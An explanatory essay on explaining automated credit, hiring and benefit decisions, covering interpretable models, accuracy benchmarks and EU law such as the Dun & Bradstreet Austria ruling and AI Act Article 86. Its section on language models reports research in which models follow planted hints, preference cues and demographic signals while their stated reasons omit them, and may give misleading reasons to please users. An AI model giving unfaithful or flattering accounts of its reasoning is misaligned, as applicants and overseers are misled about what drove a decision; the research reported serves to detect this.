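The lender could instead add information about the model's complexity, as Günther and colleagues suggest. Suppose the lender guarantees that z never changes by more than 0.1 per €1,000 of income, and gives the applicant a counterfactual whose z is 0.2 above the threshold. The applicant then knows that any income within €2,000 of the suggested one would also be enough, if nothing else changes. Without the guarantee, approval might depend on earning exactly the suggested income.

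A guarantee that makes one kind of explanation informative may not do the same for another. A limit on how fast the score can change is enough to make this counterfactual informative, but Bilodeau and colleagues note that their theorem still applies to SHAP and integrated gradients under such a limit. The first three curves in the table at the start all change slowly, yet all have an attribution of +0.2.

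A guarantee can also be too weak to be useful. A tree with three levels of questions has at most 8 different scores, which is a severe restriction. A tree with 20 levels can have more than a million, so the applicant could rule out very little in practice. SHAP values for such a tree still count as informative. Günther and colleagues therefore describe informativeness as a minimum requirement and leave open how much information an applicant needs.

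### Using a model that people can read

Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that a post-hoc explanation can't match the original model everywhere, because if it did, one could use the explanation instead of the model. An explanation that agrees with the model for 90% of people is wrong for the other 10%, and the affected person can't tell which group they are in.

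An explanation can reproduce every prediction a model makes and still give the wrong reasons. Suppose a model predicts rearrest from age and criminal history, both of which are correlated with race in the data. A second model that uses race might imitate it well, and its explanation would be "this person is predicted to be arrested because they are black", although the first model never used race. Rudin thinks the news organisation ProPublica made this kind of mistake when it analysed COMPAS, the American tool for predicting reoffending, and would rather call such explanations "summaries of predictions".

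COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors, is also Rudin's main example of needless complexity. If staff enter each factor wrongly 1% of the time, independently of the others, about 73% of forms contain at least one error. A readable model with three rules had similar error rates on data from Broward County in Florida. It predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three prior offences. A defendant can check every step and may object to the rule based on sex, which is easy to notice in such a short list.

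There are several ways to make a model readable:

- **A scorecard** adds up whole-number points, as SCHUFA's does. Rudin describes one for rearrest with five items, such as one point for being 18 to 24 on release and minus one for being 40 or older. A total of 1 means a risk of 50%, and a total of 2 means 73%.
- **A monotonic constraint** forces the score to move in only one direction as a feature increases. If z can never fall when income rises, the applicant knows that a raise won't hurt without needing an attribution. The rest of the model can still be complex.
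- **An additive model** learns a separate curve for each feature and adds up the results. *Towards the Formalization of a Trustworthy AI for Mining Interpretable Models* (2025) likens this to the scorecards used in credit. The explainable boosting machine that Amsterdam used belongs to this group. Many versions also include joint effects for pairs of features.

With an additive model, the lender can publish the whole income curve, and the applicant with an income of 70 can see that it slopes downwards, which the attribution of +0.2 does not show.

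Finding a good scorecard is harder than it looks. Rounding the weights of a logistic regression tends to make it less accurate, so programs search for the points directly by minimising

share of past cases misclassified + λ × number of items

With λ = 0.01, the program adds an item only if the item reduces errors by at least one percentage point. Searching all possible combinations of whole numbers can take a lot of computing, and choosing sensible features takes expertise that many organisations lack. Rudin considers this work less of a burden than the consequences of a flawed model.

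The curves in an additive model can be hard to read. According to Koike (2026), in *BAM*, the joint effects that common programs learn are often so irregular that nobody can check them against what experts know. Koike restricts each joint effect to a simple bell shape and reports accuracy comparable to standard additive models on six datasets. *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?* (2020) reports that different programs for fitting additive models produced different patterns. A published curve therefore shows correctly how the lender's model treats income, but it may misrepresent how income affects repayment.

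### What readable models cost in accuracy

Rudin calls it a myth that accuracy and readability necessarily conflict. Rudin argues that simple and complex models often perform about equally well on structured data with meaningful features, and that developers can find faults in the data more easily when they can read the model. In a project to predict failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1%, while interpreting the results and reworking the data improved performance much more.

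Several later comparisons support this, at least for additive models. *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* (2026) compares them with LightGBM and XGBoost, two widely used programs that combine many decision trees. It measures accuracy by AUC, which in lending is the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen defaulter a higher risk score than a randomly chosen borrower who repaid. On 24 real datasets, LightGBM averaged 0.9094, and the explainable boosting machine averaged 0.9080, almost exactly the same as XGBoost. The paper's own, more compact models trailed by 0.006 to 0.014 across all 40 datasets. In *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models* (2026), an explainable boosting machine with four joint effects ranked above XGBoost on a collection of datasets with numerical outcomes.

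*Comparison of generalised additive models and neural networks in applications* (2025), a systematic review, found that neural networks' advantage on large datasets with many features has narrowed. Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, tested 16 readable methods on 216 datasets. For yes-or-no outcomes, no method was consistently best, so a lender that tries only one readable model may miss a better one. They didn't include complex models, so their results don't show how much accuracy is lost by choosing a readable one.

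Monotonic constraints reduce a credit model's predictive performance only slightly if the lender gets the direction right. *What's the Price of Monotonicity?* (2025) measures this effect on five public credit datasets. On the two largest, with about 150,000 and a million borrowers, the constraints typically reduced AUC by less than 0.2%. Deliberately imposing the wrong direction, for example that a higher income increases the risk of default, reduced AUC by between 2.5% and 21.2%.

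Most of this evidence compares readable models with tree programs and older neural networks, which are no longer the most accurate. In the first results from *TabArena* (2025), a public benchmark for tabular data, LightGBM was close to the top. By October 2026 it had fallen to 25th of 99 entries, mostly behind tabular foundation models. These are large networks that developers train in advance on many tables. To make a prediction, the network receives past cases with known outcomes along with the new case. *TabAbax* (2026), a report on one such model, reproduces the October ranking. For the 38 datasets where the task is to predict a category, it includes these results:

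| Method | Rating | Average gap to the best method on each dataset |
|---|---|---|
| LimiX-2 (foundation model) | 1,929 | 4% |
| LightGBM (many decision trees) | 1,416 | 19% |
| Explainable boosting machine | 1,302 | 22% |
| Linear models | 1,070 | 32% |

The ratings work like chess ratings. The explainable boosting machine is rated 114 points below LightGBM, so it should beat LightGBM on about a third of datasets. It is rated 627 points below LimiX-2 and should beat it on about 3%. *Seldon TFM family* (2026) puts a newer version of LimiX-2 at the top of the overall ranking in November.

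The ratings count wins regardless of margin, and the datasets come from many fields, so the ratings don't measure how many more applicants a particular lender would judge correctly. But the gaps are large enough that Rudin's observation about small differences no longer holds for tabular data in general. The weaker claim, that accuracy and interpretability don't have to conflict, is still right, but a lender has to test both kinds of model on its own data to find out whether they do. If the complex model wrongly refuses far fewer people, rejecting it would also harm applicants.

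Rudin makes two policy proposals. The stricter one would forbid a black box for certain high-stakes decisions whenever a readable model performs equally well. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) predicted that black boxes would become rare in such decisions if organisations bore the burden of proof. With foundation models available, more organisations could probably meet that burden. The milder proposal would require anyone who introduces a black box to report how accurate readable models are on the same task. This proposal has held up better because it doesn't depend on which kind of model is more accurate. If the lender had to report that its complex model raised AUC from 0.908 to 0.909, a regulator could ask whether that was worth giving up a published income curve.

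Leonelli objects that Rudin wrote when organisations could still choose between a readable model and a black box, and that large language models have since removed that choice in many areas. The objection is convincing for decisions based on letters, medical notes or interviews, which a scorecard cannot process, but much weaker for a loan decision based on four recorded numbers. For benefit claims, Leonelli proposes using a language model to extract facts such as employment and income from the documents, and a readable probability model that experts have specified in advance to work out eligibility. A claimant could then inspect the calculation, but would still have to check whether the language model had extracted the facts correctly.

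## Decisions explained in words by a language model

In Leonelli's proposal for benefit claims, a language model, a program trained to continue text, reads the documents, and a readable model makes the decision. Organisations can also give a language model a larger role. An employer can give it a CV and a job advertisement and ask whether to interview the candidate, and an insurer can have it sort claims by urgency. Either can then ask it for reasons. A lender can instead decide with a conventional credit model and use a language model only to turn the feature attributions into a letter.

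| Use of the language model | What the organisation can store | What the stored material doesn't show |
|---|---|---|
| Judging or ranking people | Prompt, documents supplied, model version, settings, output | How much each fact in the documents counted |
| Giving reasons for its own judgement | The same, plus the full text of the reasons | Whether the stated reasons affected the judgement |
| Writing up another model's attributions | Attribution table, prompt, letter | Whether the attributions describe the credit model well |

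A language model has no short list of weights like the invented lender's. It writes its answer one piece of a word at a time and usually picks each piece partly at random, so the same CV can be accepted in one run and rejected in the next. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), a position paper, points out that the stated reasons can also vary between runs.

Switching off the random choice of words makes a model's answers easier to reproduce. Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, repeated 1,264 unedited questions this way and got the same choice every time. But Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, warn that this setting doesn't guarantee identical answers. They also had to leave GPT-3.5 out of a follow-up experiment because the model is no longer available. An employer that used it may be unable to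 rerun a candidate's case, even if it kept every prompt.

### How researchers test stated reasons

An explanation is faithful if it reflects what produced the output. To test this, researchers run a case, change something that shouldn't matter, and run it again. If the result changes, they check whether the stated reasons include what they changed.

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) traces this test to Turpin and colleagues, who in 2023 added hints to the prompt, such as an answer attributed to an expert. The models followed the hints but didn't mention them in the reasoning they wrote before answering. In 2025, Anthropic applied the test to reasoning models, which developers train to write long reasoning before the final answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in only 25% of the cases where the hint had changed its answer, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. The reasoning that left out the hint was longer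 on average, so detailed reasoning can't be taken as a sign of faithfulness.

Young extended the test to 12 reasoning models whose weights are public. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions without a hint and then with hints towards a wrong answer. In 10,276 cases, the model switched to the answer that a written hint suggested. The hint was acknowledged in the model's reasoning in 69.7% of these cases, and the rate ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across models.

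| Hint | Reasoning acknowledged it |
|---|---|
| You chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% |
| The question's metadata contain this answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone obtained this answer without authorisation | 79.4% |

These rates depend heavily on the method. A different way of classifying the same texts put the average at 82.6%. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, almost twice its result in Anthropic's study, possibly because Young's hints were more explicit. Young also ran each question only once without a hint, so some switches probably happened by chance, with no influence from the hint to acknowledge.

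In a rough keyword count, about 87.5% of the reasoning texts mentioned the hint, but only 28.6% of the final answers did. For one model, GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. An employer that stores only the final answer may therefore discard the only visible evidence of an improper influence.

Models often get their information from retrieved documents. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, gave 15 open-weight models questions with two defensible sides, along with information about which side the user preferred. When a model's answer matched the preference, its reasoning was less likely to mention a decision to follow it if the information came from a retrieved document instead of the user's message. All 15 models showed this gap, which ranged from 8 to 77 percentage points. The reasoning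 also mentioned the decision less often when the model had to infer the preference, for example from emails. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning changed the gap between documents and messages by at most 7 points.

An answer can match a preference by coincidence, so an explanation that doesn't mention the preference is weaker evidence here than in Young's test, which required the answer to change. The result is still a reason for concern in CV screening, where a model can infer a candidate's background from many small details.

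### Names and other signals in job and loan applications

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, gave language models job applications that differed only in signals of race or gender, such as the name. With a simple prompt and an instruction not to discriminate, the models treated the versions almost alike. When Karvonen and Marks added details that a real employer might include, such as a description of the company's culture or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates, interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points, in favour of Black and female candidates.

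Keyword searches and a review by GPT-4o found no mention of race or gender in the written justifications. Karvonen and Marks also examined Claude 4 Sonnet's reasoning for the 63 CVs where the decision changed with the demographic signal, and found no acknowledgement of race or gender.

Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, automated the search for such influences. A language model reads 30 applications and suggests facts that might affect the decision. The program then writes two versions of many applications, one that strengthens the fact and one that removes or reverses it, and calculates

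effect = share accepted in the first version − share accepted in the second

It reports a hidden influence if the effect is statistically significant and the reasoning cites the fact in no more than 30% of the cases where the decision flipped. Even a statement that the fact is irrelevant counts as citing it. Arcuschin and colleagues applied the method to seven models, with these results among others:

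| Decision | Signal that helped | Model | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job interview | Being a woman | Claude Sonnet 4 | 5.1 points |
| Job interview | Speaking Spanish | QwQ-32B | 4.0 points |
| Loan | Good command of English | Gemma 3 27B | 4.8 points |
| Loan | Minority religion | Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.7 points |
| University place | Being a woman | QwQ-32B | 6.0 points |

About a third of the detected effects have a 95% confidence interval that includes zero, so individual figures may not be reliable. A hidden influence also isn't necessarily unfair. An employer might have a good reason to value Spanish, although the job description in this experiment didn't mention any language.

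One pair of loan applications shows how the omission could mislead an applicant. The applications differed only in a sentence about religious affiliation. Claude Sonnet 4 refused one, describing the debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable concern, and approved the other, writing that the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed the same ratio. The refused applicant would naturally dispute the debt figure, which was correct, and would have no reason to suspect that religion had played a part.

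The direction of such biases varies between models. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, gave 14 models 24,024 pairs of applications with either a distinctively Black or a distinctively White name, and asked only for a yes or no. GPT-3.5, from 2023, accepted only the White-named candidate in 953 pairs and only the Black-named one in 443. The gap is (953 − 443)/24,024, or 2.12 percentage points. McNemar's test, which uses only the pairs with different results, checks whether chance could explain it:

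(|953 − 443| − 1)² / (953 + 443) = 186

Chance alone would produce a value above 3.84 only 5% of the time. Every later model either favoured Black-named candidates, by up to 3.01 points, or had no significant gap. GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, had no significant gap by race or gender. An audit of one version of a model is therefore weak evidence about the next version.

A result on one task may be weak evidence about other tasks. Keita and colleagues asked five older models to estimate salaries for 2,484 CVs, each in male and female versions, and the male versions got estimates 1.0% to 2.8% higher on average. The versions differed in descriptive words as well as names, so a follow-up on 300 CVs tested the two separately. When four models were instructed to act as an ordinary recruiter, a male name, title and pronouns alone raised the estimate by $911 to $1,208 in three of them.

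The same change had almost no detectable effect on how warm or assertive the candidate sounded in the models' written recommendations. Each recommendation came from a separate request, so it wasn't an explanation of the salary. But an employer that checked only the recommendations for biased wording would have missed the pay gap.

In some experiments, the candidates are equally qualified, so the right answer is not to choose one. *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026) finds that models differ considerably in how often they decline to. If a model picks a candidate anyway and its explanation cites better qualifications, that explanation is false.

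### Removing a signal inside the model

Instructions not to discriminate failed in Karvonen and Marks's realistic prompts, so they edited the model's internal representations instead. At each layer, a language model represents each piece of text as a long list of numbers, v. The edit has four steps:

1. Run the model on texts that signal one group and texts that signal the other, and average the lists for each group.
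2. Subtract one average from the other, and rescale the result to get a direction u along which the groups differ.
3. Calculate where each group's average lies along u, and take the midpoint b.
4. While the model processes an application, move every v to that midpoint:

v′ = v − (v·u − b) × u

The product v·u is the position of v along the direction. If the two groups' averages lie at 3 and −1, the midpoint is 1, and a CV at 2.5 moves down by 1.5 to reach it. Karvonen and Marks did this for race and gender together in four open-weight models. The remaining gaps were typically under 1 percentage point and always under 2.5. The edit also worked when the only signal of race was membership of a college's alumni network, a signal that deleting names would not have removed. Scores on a general knowledge test fell by 0.1 to 3.7 points.

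To do this, an employer needs access to the model's internals, and commercial services generally don't give customers that access. The edit also removes only two influences that the stated reasons had left out. Others, such as formal writing, could remain, so the edit doesn't make the stated reasons more faithful in general.

### What written reasons are good for

The evidence so far concerns what reasons omit, but they can still contain useful information. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested whether a model's explanation of one case helps others predict its answer in a similar one. They used 7,000 pairs of cases, mostly real records such as patients or employees, that differed in at most two features. Five other models predicted the second answer with and without the explanation, and the measure is

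gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rises from 70% to 79%, for example, the explanation has prevented 9 of every 30 errors, a gain of 0.3. The 18 models in the study, including GPT-5.2 and models from the Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families, achieved gains of 0.11 to 0.37. A model's own explanations also helped more than explanations by other models that had given the same answer.

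This is compatible with the hiring results. If changing the name flips 4 decisions in 100, an explanation that ignores names can still help predict most of the other 96. Average usefulness is therefore poor evidence that a model isn't discriminating. Mayne and colleagues also found that 5% to 15% of explanations were highly misleading, meaning all five predictors got the second case wrong. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue straight towards four men, citing a principle of not intervening, but swerved when the men and women changed places.

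Applicants can check some reasons without access to the model. For example, a job applicant who reads "no management experience" can compare it with their CV. Rastogi asked small language models to choose between possible answers to quiz questions and to name a fact missing from a rejected answer's profile. In about 32% of the specific complaints, the profile did contain the supposedly missing fact.

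Unlike a table of attributions, written reasons also allow follow-up questions. The candidate could ask whether two more years of experience would have changed the result. But the reply is only a prediction, and *From Plausible to Actionable* warns that language models may give misleading reasons to please the user, so the decision isn't necessarily wrong just because the model agrees with the candidate's objection. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) asked models to edit an input so that their own prediction would change, and larger models succeeded much more often.

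Rerunning a case with one detail changed is more reliable than asking the model to explain its decision. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) run a prompt 30 times, edit one detail, and run it another 30 times. In one case, a model misdescribed a piece of code in 26 of 30 runs. After they renamed two misleading labels in the code, it did so in 1 of 30. A full investigation with 5 to 15 such experiments cost about $1 to $2. Three tools that read a model's internal activity did not help another model predict the effect of an edit any better than the conversation alone.

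Suppose the invented lender had used a language model to decide, and the model approved the applicant's file in 12 of 30 runs. With the missed payment removed from the file, it approved the loan in 27 of 30. The missed payment clearly mattered, but so did chance, since the model approved the loan in 40% of runs even with it on file. Comparing one run of each version could easily mislead, because at these rates the two decisions would match 42% of the time (0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.1), wrongly suggesting that the missed payment made no difference.

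The lender should also test an irrelevant edit, because any change to the text can affect the result. Rastogi compared adding the supposedly missing fact to a rejected candidate's profile with adding an unrelated sentence of similar length as a control. In one experiment the fact changed the choice more often than the control did, but other comparisons were inconclusive.

Asking a model for reasons can change its decision. With one of Karvonen and Marks's prompts, three models had a racial gap of 6 to 9 points when they answered only yes or no, and no measurable gap when they had to reason first. An employer that asks for only a yes or no, and later asks for reasons, may therefore get reasons for a decision the model would not have made if it had reasoned first.

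### Turning attributions into a letter

A language model has an easier task when it only writes up another model's attributions, and the lender can check the letter against the attribution table. *How good is my story?* (2024) uses a second language model to extract the letter's claims, which a program then compares with the SHAP values.

In the comparison with the average applicant, the invented applicant's missed payment had an attribution of −0.64 and credit use had −0.60, out of a total of −2.04. A letter that mentions only these two covers 61% of the total. If it adds that the applicant "has struggled with bills since moving house", the features and their order are still right, but the link between the move and the missed payment is made up, and nothing in the table can confirm or refute it.

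The narratives do well when compared with the table. *Explingo* (2024) concludes that language models can write high-quality narratives of SHAP explanations, although it used the same model, GPT-4o, to write and grade them. In *NEURON* (2026), a medical system, the narratives covered 94% of the total attribution, and the factors they mentioned hardly varied between runs. They scored 0.79 for how well they made sense to clinicians, compared with 0.27 for the raw SHAP values. But a letter that matches the table perfectly can still mislead if the attributions describe the credit model poorly.

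It is less clear that such a text helps readers make better judgements. *Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) tested highly rated narratives about forecasts of a household's electricity use, with two language models standing in for human readers. In one task, the models estimated how far off each forecast was. They were right 41.7% of the time with the attributions and accuracy figures, and 39.2% when they also had the narrative, a difference well within chance. The narratives didn't improve the models' accuracy in any of five tasks, but they raised the models' confidence, as did text with no useful content.

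When the input data were abnormal, the narratives made the readers less likely to notice that a forecast was unreliable. People may react differently, but the risk for refusal letters is serious. If the missed payment belongs to someone else with the same name, a fluent paragraph about payment difficulties could make the false entry more convincing.

### Human reasons can be unfaithful too

Employers discriminated by name long before they used language models. Keita and colleagues cite an experiment with more than 83,000 job applications in which distinctively Black names reduced the rate of contact from employers by 2.1 percentage points. Such experiments measure employers' decisions but not their reasons, because employers seldom explain why they didn't contact an applicant.

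Psychologists have tested the reasons people give for their choices. In 1977 Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers strongly favoured the pair on the far right, but none mentioned its position as a reason. In a 2005 study by Eric Uhlmann and Geoffrey Cohen, people judging male and female applicants for police chief tended to treat whichever qualifications the man had as the important ones. Claude Sonnet 4's changing assessments of the same debt ratio follow a similar pattern.

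An investigator can test a language model by giving it the same CV under 100 different names. This does not work with a recruiter, who will recognise the CV the second time. Hidden influences are therefore easier to find in a model, if the employer allows the test. However, if many employers use the same model, a candidate who applies to several of them faces the same bias each time.

In Uhlmann and Cohen's study, the discrimination disappeared when people committed to the hiring criteria before learning the applicant's gender. An employer using a language model can similarly fix the criteria in advance and have the model record only whether each CV meets them. A candidate could then dispute a specific entry, such as "no management experience", by pointing to the relevant line of the CV.

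## What the law requires decision-makers to explain

The leading EU ruling on what companies have to explain about automated decisions is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). The case began when a mobile phone operator in Austria refused a €10-a-month contract to a customer, known in court as CK, because an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated CK as a poor risk. CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, and the dispute eventually reached the Court of Justice.

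Dun & Bradstreet had told CK that it gave certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". It had also disclosed a score showing very good credit standing. But according to the Vienna court that later heard the case, the profile actually used had rated CK as unable to pay even €10 a month. Even a clear explanation of the disclosed score would therefore not have explained the refusal.

The data protection authority ordered the company to disclose more. The company appealed, citing trade secrets, and lost in October 2019. It then disclosed nothing further, and the city of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the judgment, considered that good enough. CK sued again, and the Vienna court appointed an expert to work out what the company owed. The expert listed:

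- the personal data used, such as date of birth, address and sex
- the formula behind the score
- the value CK had received for each factor
- the ranges within which different data receive the same value

The expert also wanted a list of scores that the company had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after, so that CK could check the answer. With all this, CK could have recalculated the score, as anyone can with the invented lender's formula. The Vienna court asked the EU court whether the law required the company to disclose this much.

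### What the court held

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right to access data about themselves. Under Article 15(1)(h), people subject to an automated decision can also obtain "meaningful information about the logic involved". The words "explanation of the decision" appear only in a recital, an introductory passage that isn't binding on its own. Scholars therefore disagreed about whether the GDPR gave people a full right to an explanation or only a limited right to be informed, as recounted in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law* (Górski, 2026).

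The court decided that Article 15(1)(h) gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the automated procedure works and of its result. It reasoned that the article is meant to help people use their GDPR rights to express their view on an automated decision and contest it, which they can't do effectively without understanding the reasons for it.

The court compared the GDPR's language versions to establish what "logic" means. The Czech and Polish texts use words for "procedure" and "principles", so the company has to explain the procedure and principles it "actually applied" to reach the specific result. The explanation has to be concise and easy to understand, and a complex model doesn't excuse the company from giving one.

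Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this standard, because most people could not follow either. The expert's list alone would therefore not have been enough. But the court rejected only the "mere communication" of a formula, so a national court could still order disclosure of parts of one along with an explanation in plain language.

The court suggested that it may be enough to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result. This is close to a counterfactual explanation, but one counterfactual would probably not be enough, because the court requires that people be able to understand which of their data were used in the decision. If the invented lender wrote only that an income of €50,000 would have led to approval, that would be true, but the applicant would not learn that the lender had also used missed payments, credit use and years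 at the address. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a non-binding press release, adds that people should understand how the company used their data. A letter with the four recorded values and the four changes that would each have reversed the refusal should meet both versions of the test.

People who want to check whether their data are correct have to rely on a different part of Article 15, the general right to a copy of their personal data. This right also covers any available information about the source of data they didn't supply themselves. The consumer in Lower Saxony who couldn't find out who had given SCHUFA a disputed address could have used it. For the invented applicant, this right matters more than the explanation, because an accurate account of how the model treats a missed payment doesn't show that someone else missed the payment.

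CK could use both rights. If Dun & Bradstreet had withheld the profile it sent to the phone operator, CK was entitled to see it. If that profile differed from the favourable score, the company also had to explain the difference.

The Vienna court had wanted CK to be able to verify the explanation personally, but the EU court didn't require this. The company breaks the law if it explains a procedure it never applied, but CK may not be able to tell. Checking requires access to the model and to the records of the decision.

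### Who decides about trade secrets

Under EU law, information is a trade secret if it isn't generally known, has commercial value because it is secret, and belongs to someone who has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. SCHUFA could hardly claim that the points it publishes are a trade secret, though it might claim this for the analysis behind them. A company like Dun & Bradstreet, which publishes neither, has a stronger claim.

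The court held that a company must give information it claims is secret to the data protection authority or a court, rather than simply refuse to answer. The authority or court then weighs the company's interests against the person's and decides how much the person may see. The court also found an Austrian law incompatible with the GDPR because it generally denied access whenever access would compromise a trade secret, while the GDPR requires the interests to be balanced case by case.

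The same procedure applies when an answer contains data about other people, as the expert's list of scores would have. An authority could compare CK's score with those of similar customers and confirm that the company had applied the same rule to everyone, without showing CK anyone else's record. In trade secret lawsuits, EU law already allows courts to limit access to documents to a small group that must include at least one person from each side and their lawyers.

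National courts had been balancing these interests before 2025. According to Górski, they usually required companies to disclose the categories of data, the main factors, the purpose of the model and the role of automation, but let them keep the source code and exact parameters secret. People weren't entitled to recalculate their scores. The main effect of the EU ruling is that someone other than the company has to examine what the company wants to withhold. The ruling doesn't necessarily lead to more disclosure than national courts already required.

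This protection is slow. More than five years passed between CK's victory in October 2019 and the EU ruling in February 2025, and the case then returned to Vienna. Few people would pursue a €10 phone contract for that long. A company can avoid much of the dispute by explaining how different data would have changed the result, since this reveals little of the formula.

### Decisions without a human

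The right in Article 15(1)(h) is tied to the decisions described in Article 22, which are "based solely on automated processing" and have legal effects or affect a person in a similarly significant way. An example in the GDPR is the automatic refusal of an online credit application.

Article 22 prohibits such decisions unless they are necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by a law that includes safeguards, or based on the person's explicit consent. Where an organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person can express a view, contest the decision and demand that a human intervene.

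The word "solely" creates two ways to avoid these duties. One is to split the work between two organisations. A credit bureau can argue that it only calculates a score and the bank decides, while the bank can argue that it doesn't know how the bureau calculated the score. The applicant then gets no explanation from either.

The EU court dealt with this argument in December 2023 in a case about SCHUFA. It held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. The credit bureau then owes the explanation, which is why Dun & Bradstreet had to provide one even though it had not refused CK anything.

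It isn't clear how much a lender must rely on a score to meet the "strongly" standard. If the invented lender refuses everyone with a score below 0.80, the score determines the result. If an employee reads every file and approves a third of the applicants below the threshold, the score has much less influence, and the bureau that supplied it could reasonably argue that it made no decision.

The other way to avoid the duties is to have an employee confirm each result. Whether this is enough depends on how much the employee really decides. In the largest case so far to turn on this condition, no employee confirmed the results. The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* reports that Uber's system automatically suspended drivers' accounts for suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and closed them permanently if the ratings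 stayed low. Drivers lost their income from Uber while they were locked out.

The case began when a human rights organisation took the complaints of 171 drivers in France to the French data protection authority. Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands, so the Dutch authority investigated the incidents, which took place between 2018 and 2022. It found that Uber had broken the prohibition on fully automated decisions and had not told drivers enough about them. Uber has stopped the practices and appealed, and no court has given a final judgment.

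The second finding concerns Article 13, which requires companies to tell people about automated decisions when they collect their data. CK's right under Article 15 applies on request, usually after a decision. Even a driver who had received a perfect general notice on joining Uber would have needed Article 15 to find out why the system had flagged them for suspected fraud on a particular day. The fine goes to the state, so a driver who wants an explanation or compensation has to claim it separately.

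The European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR in November 2025. They would clarify that a company can rely on Article 22's contract exception even if a human could have made the decision. Lenders could then automate refusals with less legal risk. The proposal would keep the right to an explanation but let companies refuse access requests that people abuse for purposes other than protecting their data. A lender might try to use this against an applicant who is gathering evidence for a lawsuit. The proposal is separate from the AI Act amendments that the EU adopted in July 2026. The consultancy usd expects agreement on the remaining proposals in the first half of 2027 (*Digital Omnibus on AI*).

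### Newer rights for borrowers and for people judged by high-risk AI

Two newer EU laws give people a right to an explanation even if an employee made the final decision. The revised Consumer Credit Directive has applied since 20 November 2026 and covers consumer loans. The AI Act covers the uses on its high-risk list, including recruitment, access to public benefits and creditworthiness checks.

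| | GDPR, Article 15 | Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18 | AI Act, Article 86 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role of automation | The decision is solely automated | The credit assessment involves automated processing of personal data | The decision is based on the output of a high-risk system |
| Who has to explain | The organisation responsible for the data processing | The lender | The organisation using the system |
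| What it has to explain | The logic involved, its significance and the envisaged consequences | The assessment, including the logic and risks of the processing and its effects on the decision | The system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision |

Suppose an employee of the invented lender reads the application, sees the score of 0.73 and refuses the loan after some thought. The lender could argue that Article 15(1)(h) doesn't apply because the decision wasn't solely automated. The directive still applies, because the assessment involved automated processing. The applicant can therefore ask for a clear explanation, express a view and have the lender review the decision.

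The directive also restricts what information lenders may use. According to Górski, Article 18(3) requires relevant and accurate information on income, expenses and "other financial and economic circumstances" that is necessary and proportionate to the credit. Income and missed payments qualify, but years at the address are harder to defend as a financial circumstance. An applicant who learns that this feature lowered the score could therefore object to its use even if the recorded figure is correct.

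Member states have to write the directive into national law, so the details may differ between countries. The directive also doesn't cover every contract that involves a credit check. An ordinary phone contract generally doesn't count as credit because the customer pays for the service month by month, so a person in CK's position would still depend on the GDPR.

The right to an explanation in Article 86 of the EU AI Act covers more decisions than the GDPR's right but has more conditions. The decision must have a legal or similarly significant effect, and the person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. If a recruiter rejects a job applicant based on a high-risk system's ranking, the applicant could meet these conditions, but the GDPR's right might not apply because the recruiter was involved.

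Article 86 applies "only to the extent" that EU law doesn't already provide the same right elsewhere, which suggests that it fills whatever gaps other laws leave. One gap in credit scoring is that a self-employed person who borrows for business isn't a consumer under the Consumer Credit Directive. If an employee of the lender makes the final decision, the GDPR may not help the borrower either, and Article 86 would then be the only one of the three rights available. Górski therefore goes too far in concluding that Article 86 doesn't apply to credit scoring at all because the directive covers the subject.

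### Whether Article 86 was postponed

Article 86 was due to apply from 2 August 2026. In July 2026 the European Union postponed the main duties for systems on the high-risk list, including logging, to 2 December 2027, partly because technical standards weren't ready.

The postponement covers only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III of the AI Act. Article 86 is in a later chapter, and the amendments skip from Article 77 to Article 95, so it kept its original date. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's briefing, likewise explains that provisions the amendment didn't postpone apply from 2 August 2026.

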